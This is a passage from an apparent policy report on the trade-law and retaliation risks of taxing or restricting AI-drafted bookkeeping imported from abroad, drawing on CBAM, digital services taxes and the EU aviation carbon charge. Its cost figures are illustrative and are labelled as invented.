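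The lapse doesn't override GATS either. If the country promised national treatment for cross-border bookkeeping, a duty only on foreign accounts would very probably break that promise. The EU has long held that services aren't subject to customs duties at all. Jose mentions the possibility that any such duty would in practice be an internal tax and so fall outside WTO rules. That goes too far for a sector the country has opened, because Article XVII applies to taxes on services as it does to any other measure.

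The Agreement on Electronic Commerce wouldn't prevent an even-handed token tax. It bans customs duties between its parties but allows internal taxes that are consistent with WTO rules. But a government that charged only foreign suppliers and called the charge a tax would invite a challenge under both the agreement and WTO rules.

### Demands for source code

Checking a supplier's claims about AI may require inspecting its software, which several trade agreements restrict. Under the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can't demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using a company's software. The CPTPP, a trade agreement of mostly Pacific countries that the UK has joined, has a similar rule for mass-market software but excludes software for critical infrastructure. The EU-UK trade agreement also has a source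 code rule. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce appears to have no such rule, since the official factsheet doesn't list one.

Exceptions to the bans on demanding source code vary between trade agreements. The USMCA lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it protects the code from disclosure. A tax authority that suspected a developer of misreporting tokens could probably use that exception, but it couldn't require every developer to deposit its code before selling in the country. The agreement between the EU and the UK makes clear that its general exceptions can cover certification procedures, which leaves more room for tests before sale. The EU's AI Act lets market authorities ask for a high-risk system's source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

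These clauses predate the rise of large language models, and it isn't clear that they protect a model's weights, because nobody writes weights as code. A developer would say that the weights are the most valuable part of its software and that a rule protecting only the code around them would be pointless. A regulator would say that the treaty should be read literally. No panel has ruled on the question.

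The clauses matter less for imported accounts, because they protect software that a company brings to market and products that contain it, and a set of accounts contains no software. The home country can ask for the checker's name, the log of corrections and the token bill without requiring access to anyone's code. The clauses would apply if the country regulated the model that its own bookkeepers rent from abroad and made access to the code a condition of sale.

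## Preparing for retaliation and building a coalition

A government may have to withdraw a measure even if it complies with trade law, because trading partners can raise tariffs without waiting for a ruling. Before restricting or charging for AI-drafted accounts from abroad, a government needs to estimate how other governments will respond and what that would cost.

### Estimating the cost

Suppose a measure would protect €3 billion of value over five years, and retaliation would cost €4 billion over the same period. If p is the probability of retaliation, the expected gain in billions is 3 − 4p. The measure pays only if retaliation is less than 75% likely. At 50% the expected gain is €1 billion, and at 90% there is an expected loss of €600 million. (All these figures are invented.)

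The €4 billion is what the regulating country loses from lower sales and lower prices, which isn't the same as the tariff bill. If the retaliating country would have bought €40 billion of its goods over the five years, and a tariff cuts those sales by €10 billion, a quarter of the lost sales is profit and wages that people can't earn elsewhere. That loss is €2.5 billion. Exporters also lower their prices by 5% to keep the other €30 billion of sales, which costs them €1.5 billion.

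The calculation changes if the government would give way. If it withdrew the measure after one year of retaliation, it would have gained €0.6 billion and lost €0.8 billion. Retaliation would then have to be about 94% likely before the measure's expected losses exceeded its expected gains. But foreign governments are more likely to retaliate against a government they expect to give way, so a reputation for flexibility could also raise p.

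The government has to know who would lose money to judge how likely retaliation is. A tax on directly imported AI falls on a few large, mostly American developers with good access to their own government. A charge on accounts prepared abroad falls on thousands of small offices that have little influence individually, but a country such as India, where outsourced services are a major export, has a strong interest in defending them.

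Foreign governments also differ in their power to retaliate. Antigua's WTO award against the United States was worth only $21 million a year, whereas the United States can impose tariffs under its own law. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices that it finds are unreasonable or discriminatory and also harm American commerce. In July 2026 the USTR used this power to put a 25% tariff on most imports from Brazil, after more than a year of investigation, several rounds of talks and a two-day hearing (International Trade Insights' *Trade Newsletter July 2026* (2026)). A government facing such a case therefore has time to negotiate.

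Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 also allows the United States to respond to discrimination with extra tariffs and import bans. It has played little part in modern trade policy, but Morgan Lewis' *ITC Seeks Public Input on Implementation of Long-Dormant Section 338 Trade Authority* (2026) reports that the US International Trade Commission is now working out how to apply it. Retaliation can also target services. In December 2025 USTR threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral as possible targets.

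For AI, the most damaging retaliation might be to cut off supply. When the United States closed Fable 5 to foreigners in June 2026, the order took effect within hours. A bookkeeping firm could switch to a model it had already downloaded, but other businesses might find nothing as good. If losing access cost home firms another €2 billion, the total loss in the invented case would be €6 billion, and the measure would bring a net gain only if retaliation was less than 50% likely. The regulating country should therefore find out which of its businesses could switch models, and how quickly, before it announces anything.

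### The charge on foreign airlines

The EU brought aviation into its carbon market on 1 January 2012. Any airline that flew into or out of an EU airport had to surrender allowances for emissions from the whole flight. American airlines objected that a flight from San Francisco to London produces only 9% of its emissions in EU airspace. They challenged the law in a British court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. On 21 December 2011 the Court of Justice upheld the law, reasoning that the charge applied only to airlines that chose to use EU airports.

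Other governments were not persuaded. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and more than twenty countries met in Moscow to agree on possible countermeasures. Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary prohibit American airlines from complying.

On 12 November 2012, five months before the first allowances were due, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights to and from countries outside Europe. President Obama signed the American law two weeks later anyway. The EU adopted the suspension in April 2013 and kept the charge on flights within Europe. It presented the retreat as a chance for the International Civil Aviation Organization to agree on a global scheme. The organization agreed on one in 2016, but that scheme requires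 airlines to offset only some of the growth in their emissions. The EU has extended the suspension several times, most recently in 2023, to the end of 2026.

The EU got an international scheme out of the dispute, though a much weaker one than its own. It also learned that a favourable judgment from its own court did not protect Airbus in China.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a small percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users, for example from advertising. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019. The US Trade Representative found it discriminatory and announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them in January 2021 before collecting anything. In June 2021 it announced and immediately suspended similar tariffs on six more countries, including the UK and India. That autumn, a truce ended the tariff threats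 and let most of these countries keep their taxes while they negotiated a global replacement, which has never taken effect.

Congress considered a different kind of retaliation in 2025. According to Reuters' *Tax bill contains 'sledgehammer' for Trump to retaliate against foreign digital taxes*, Section 899 of a large tax bill would have let the Treasury list countries with unfair taxes, including digital services taxes. The Treasury could then have raised American tax rates on those countries' residents and companies by up to 20 percentage points. About 17 countries had a digital services tax or had announced one. The House passed the bill on 22 May. Axios reported that the Senate's version would have limited the increase to 15 points.

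Congress removed Section 899 before the bill became law on 4 July 2025, after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum tax on corporate profits, the Republicans' other main complaint. The threat had therefore won a concession. Nothing like Section 899 appears to have passed since.

The deal didn't cover digital services taxes, which some countries have kept and others have dropped. Canada was due to collect the first payments from its tax on 30 June 2025, for revenue going back to 2022. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later. India had abolished its levy on online advertising that April. The UK kept its 2% tax when it made its own trade deal with the United States, and France, Italy, Spain and Austria also appear to have kept theirs. The European Commission dropped the idea of an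 EU-wide tax, a decision that Brussels Report, a commentary site, attributes to American pressure.

The dispute has since widened to other rules. In July 2026 Trump said the United States would investigate the EU over its fines on technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). An AI tax paid mainly by American developers would become part of the same dispute, even if its purpose was to limit AI delegation.

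### CBAM under pressure

The United States has objected to CBAM although it has little at stake. Once the free allowances end, the charge would cost American exporters about €351 million a year, or 0.14% of the value of their goods exports to the EU, according to Sandbag (2025). Tsai (2026), in *What the EU's carbon market is costing American industry*, puts the losses higher, at more than a billion dollars by 2028. Even that is small compared with US-EU trade, so the size of a charge poorly predicts how strongly a country will react.

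In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU promised to address American concerns about CBAM (Squire Patton Boggs) and to look for extra flexibility in applying the charge, particularly for small American businesses. A year later, the US government said that the EU had not kept its commitments and threatened action unless it also scaled back its environmental and human rights rules for companies (Wälde 2026, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*).

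In October 2026 USTR began asking whether CBAM and its planned expansion harm American producers (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*). The notice was a request for comments by 9 November, according to the updated listings in PRIA's *USTR Seeks Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers for 2026 Report* (2025), though news reports called it an investigation. It doesn't appear to be a formal Section 301 case, which would have to begin with an announcement under that law and a request for talks with the EU. USTR can't impose tariffs based on a request for comments, but it could use the answers to justify a case later.

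The United States may not need a trade case against CBAM to press the EU over it. In November, USTR (2026) decided that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies gave it grounds to act under Section 301. It proposed tariffs that include 15% on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese ones, with comments due on 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). Those cases are not about carbon, but the EU will presumably have to negotiate over them and CBAM at the same time.

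India objects to CBAM's effect on its steel exports and argues that richer countries should bear more of the cost of climate policy. When the EU and India concluded a trade agreement in January 2026, the EU did not exempt Indian steel from CBAM. It promised to give India any flexibility on CBAM that it gives another country, offered technical cooperation, and planned €500 million of support for cutting Indian emissions. The agreement resolved less of the dispute than the EU had hoped, and by November Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) reported growing opposition. The promise to India also gives the EU more reason to avoid CBAM concessions to the United States, since India could claim them too.

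EU governments agreed in June to let the Commission exempt goods from CBAM in an emergency, but set a higher threshold than it had wanted (Makuch, 2026, *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch*). The European Parliament resisted in September. The December deal, which adds 417 products, includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). European farmers' complaints about fertiliser prices probably did more to bring about the brake than foreign threats did. The deal also tightens the rules against evasion (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*), so, at least on paper, CBAM has expanded under pressure.

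### Why some measures lasted

| Measure | What other governments could threaten | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon charge on long-haul flights | Aircraft orders and flight rights | Suspended before the first payment |
| Canada's digital services tax | Access to the market that buys about three quarters of Canada's goods exports | Dropped before the first payment |
| UK's digital services tax | Tariffs on part of its exports | Survived a trade deal |
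| CBAM | Tariffs, complaints at the WTO and pressure in trade talks | Expanded, with payments due to start in 2027 |

Trade dependence explains better than legal strength why some governments backed down under threat of retaliation and others did not. Canada could not sustain a long dispute with the United States, and Airbus could not replace its Chinese customers, while the UK, which kept its tax, sells most of its exports outside the United States. A court had upheld the airline charge before the EU suspended it, and the WTO has never ruled on the British tax.

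Domestic support mattered too. EU steelmakers are losing their free allowances, so if the EU abandoned CBAM, it would have to return the allowances or leave its mills exposed to foreign competition. No comparable European industry depended on charging foreign airlines for emissions over the Pacific. Companies and foreign governments also had reasons to adapt to CBAM instead of fighting it, because it began with two years of reporting, charges importers in the EU, and lets foreign governments keep the revenue by pricing carbon themselves.

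Four cases are too few to prove much, and CBAM's survival isn't yet certain. The EU dropped its airline charge after airlines had started to owe allowances but before they had to surrender any, and CBAM is now at the same stage.

This suggests giving an AI charge a reporting period, a low initial rate and a credit for foreign tax. Starting with a bill for years of past use, like the one that brought down the Canadian tax, would be a mistake. It would also help if domestic bookkeepers accepted their own token tax in return for the border charge, because they would then defend the charge.

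### Climate clubs

A country that acts alone can lose business to other countries and has to face retaliation by itself. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff penalizes countries for not joining, so it applies to chairs and wine as well as steel.

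Suppose joining a climate club would cost a country €2 billion a year, and the country sells club members €100 billion of goods a year. A 3% tariff on all those goods would cost it up to €3 billion, so joining may be cheaper. If the members charged only for carbon, and the charge came to 10% on €5 billion of steel, staying out would cost at most €500 million, less than joining would. This is why Nordhaus preferred a general tariff to an adjustment like CBAM.

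He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made real emissions cuts held together, because every region did better by letting the others pay. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly all the regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff left many outside, because cutting emissions that much cost them more than the tariff did. In a later simulation, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour made a higher price work by designing the penalties to do outsiders the most damage.

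Nordhaus accepted that trade law would have to change, because such a tariff breaks both the limits on import duties and the most-favoured-nation rule. His proposal also assumes that outsiders will join if joining costs them less than the tariff. If a large outsider retaliated with its own tariffs, some members might find it cheaper to leave the club. The Climate Club that Germany and the other G7 countries launched in 2022 has no penalty tariff. The Montreal Protocol did restrict trade with non-members, but only in the substances it controlled and some products containing them.

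An AI club would need an entry condition that members could compare across countries, such as a minimum token tax rate. A duty to check accounts has no rate, so members would have to inspect one another's laws and enforcement, much as Trager and colleagues propose in their plan to certify countries. Either club would have to persuade exporters in outside countries, such as furniture makers, that they should pay a penalty for how other businesses in their country keep their books.

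Governments can also build a coalition gradually, without a treaty, by copying one another. *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) lists the UK, Norway and Taiwan as preparing carbon border charges modelled on or similar to the EU's, and Thailand, Turkey and Chile as studying them. Each new scheme makes it harder to single out the EU for retaliation.

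### A joint token tax

Countries that import most of their AI could adopt a token tax together, without waiting for the United States or China. The tax Irwin and colleagues propose would suit them because it is due where the user is, so each country could collect it on foreign models. If members taxed business use at a common rate, accounts traded between them would need no border charge. Members could also share the cost of auditing developers. An office would find it harder to reserve its low-AI work for the regulated market.

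Most leading AI suppliers are American or Chinese, so a group of importers would be taxing companies that it can't easily replace. The EU has even promised to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, as GMF, a transatlantic think tank, notes in its summary of the 2025 joint statement. The suppliers can leave, and their governments can threaten tariffs or withhold models.

But suppliers also want customers. Suppose a developer makes €100 million a year in profit in each of ten countries, and systems to report tokens by country would cost it €300 million a year. It would leave if one country demanded this, but comply if all ten did, because leaving all ten would cost it €1 billion a year in profit. If an American developer did leave, a Chinese one might take its customers, which the American government would presumably dislike. Product delays in the EU since 2023 also suggest that suppliers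 want to keep their customers, since Google and Apple held products back but released them there within a year.

The importers' bargaining power depends on their staying together, and the EU's record on that is mixed. EU tax laws normally need every member state's agreement. The Commission proposed an EU digital services tax in 2018, but it failed the next year because Ireland and the Nordic members opposed it. CBAM needed only a qualified majority because the EU passed it as an environmental measure. A joint token tax would probably need unanimity, unless the willing countries acted outside the EU's ordinary procedure. The United States could also offer any doubtful member a lower tariff to stay out.

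A coalition can prepare for retaliation by agreeing in advance how to respond if an outsider punishes one of its members. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond to economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or with limits on services, procurement and intellectual property. A threat to restrict American services is more credible from 27 countries than from one, though carrying it out would also raise costs for the European businesses that use those services.

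A charge on embedded AI use would face opposition from countries that export services as well as countries that build models. For example, an Indian office that drafts accounts for a European client may rent an American model, but the office stands to lose the contract. A coalition against AI delegation therefore has to win over both groups of countries.

### Recognising foreign rules

Members of a coalition don't need identical rules if each accepts the others' tests or standards. A country may accept a foreign laboratory's tests while insisting on its own standard, so a model developer needs only one round of testing. Or it may accept the foreign standard as good enough, so a product that is legal in one country is legal in both.

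Accepting tests done by foreign bodies is much easier to negotiate. GMF reports that under the 2025 joint statement, American bodies can check the cybersecurity of products bound for the EU, and that the two sides plan a recognition agreement on cybersecurity that would also align their standards. For bookkeeping, the home country could let a foreign accountancy body inspect whether offices meet the home country's duty to check, even if the foreign country has no such duty.

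Accepting a foreign standard makes more sense if the two countries reach the same result in different ways. One might require a person to check every set of accounts, while the other requires checks on a sample and makes the accounting office insure its clients against errors. If serious errors are equally rare under both systems, the first country gives up little by recognising the second. But if its real aim is to keep people in the work, recognition would undermine that aim, because the second system employs far fewer of them.

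Recognition also creates a loophole, because an office in a recognised country could buy unchecked accounts from elsewhere and resell them under its own name. To close it, the agreement would have to apply to where the work took place, not where the seller is, and each government would have to audit subcontractors for the other's benefit. The agreement should also include a procedure for suspending recognition if either country stops enforcing its rule. Suspending one partner for a documented failure is less likely to provoke retaliation than imposing a new restriction on every country.

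### Protectionism and poorer exporters

In August 2026, Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, compared CBAM with US steel tariffs and wrote that it "differs in form but not in substance". The Commission replied that CBAM charges every country according to verified emissions, with little or no charge on low-carbon goods (S&P Global's *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim* (2026)). The Commission has the stronger argument, because a foreign mill can reduce the CBAM charge by cleaning up its production but can't reduce an ordinary tariff that way. Still, firms that simply want less competition can support a measure that has an honest purpose.

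The Foreign Pollution Fee Act, an American bill, is a more protectionist version. Burton and colleagues say it would charge imports that pollute more than American goods, without putting any carbon price on American producers. The fee would double for goods from non-market economies. An AI charge on imports without a matching tax at home could also be criticized as protectionist, as could a requirement to have accounts checked by bookkeepers based in the home country. A government that does want to protect its bookkeepers' jobs should expect justified accusations of protectionism from abroad.

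Poorer exporters also object that even an equal charge can be harder for them to bear. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, China, India and other large trading partners criticised CBAM as protectionist (GMF's *Competitiveness Check*). UNCTAD estimated in 2021 that a charge of $44 a tonne would reduce developing countries' incomes by $5.9 billion and raise developed countries' by $2.5 billion. The estimate predates CBAM's final design, but its direction is plausible because many poorer countries have older plants and no carbon price to deduct.

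Low wages could help poorer exporters under a border charge on AI use. An office in Dhaka that pays people to do the bookkeeping uses few tokens and should owe almost nothing. But verification can cost more than the charge on a small contract, and without it the office would be charged a default value based on firms that use much more AI. A duty to check would be easier for the office to meet if the home country accepted Bangladeshi qualifications.

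The regulating country could pay for these checks out of the revenue. CBAM is a poor model for this, because 75% of its revenue is due to go to the EU budget and 25% to member states, with no share reserved for poorer exporters. The Foreign Pollution Fee Act is more generous. It would give poorer partner countries five years to meet its conditions for lower fees, compared with three for richer ones, and they might also get financial and technical help.

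Exempting poorer countries altogether would be simpler. A 2011 WTO waiver lets members favour service suppliers from the least developed countries, so an exemption for Bangladesh would have some legal support, but one for India would not. An exemption would, however, give larger firms elsewhere a reason to open a small office in Dhaka and send their AI-drafted accounts through it. The home country could limit the exemption to offices whose payroll is large enough for the work they sell, which it could check with only wage records and an invoice.
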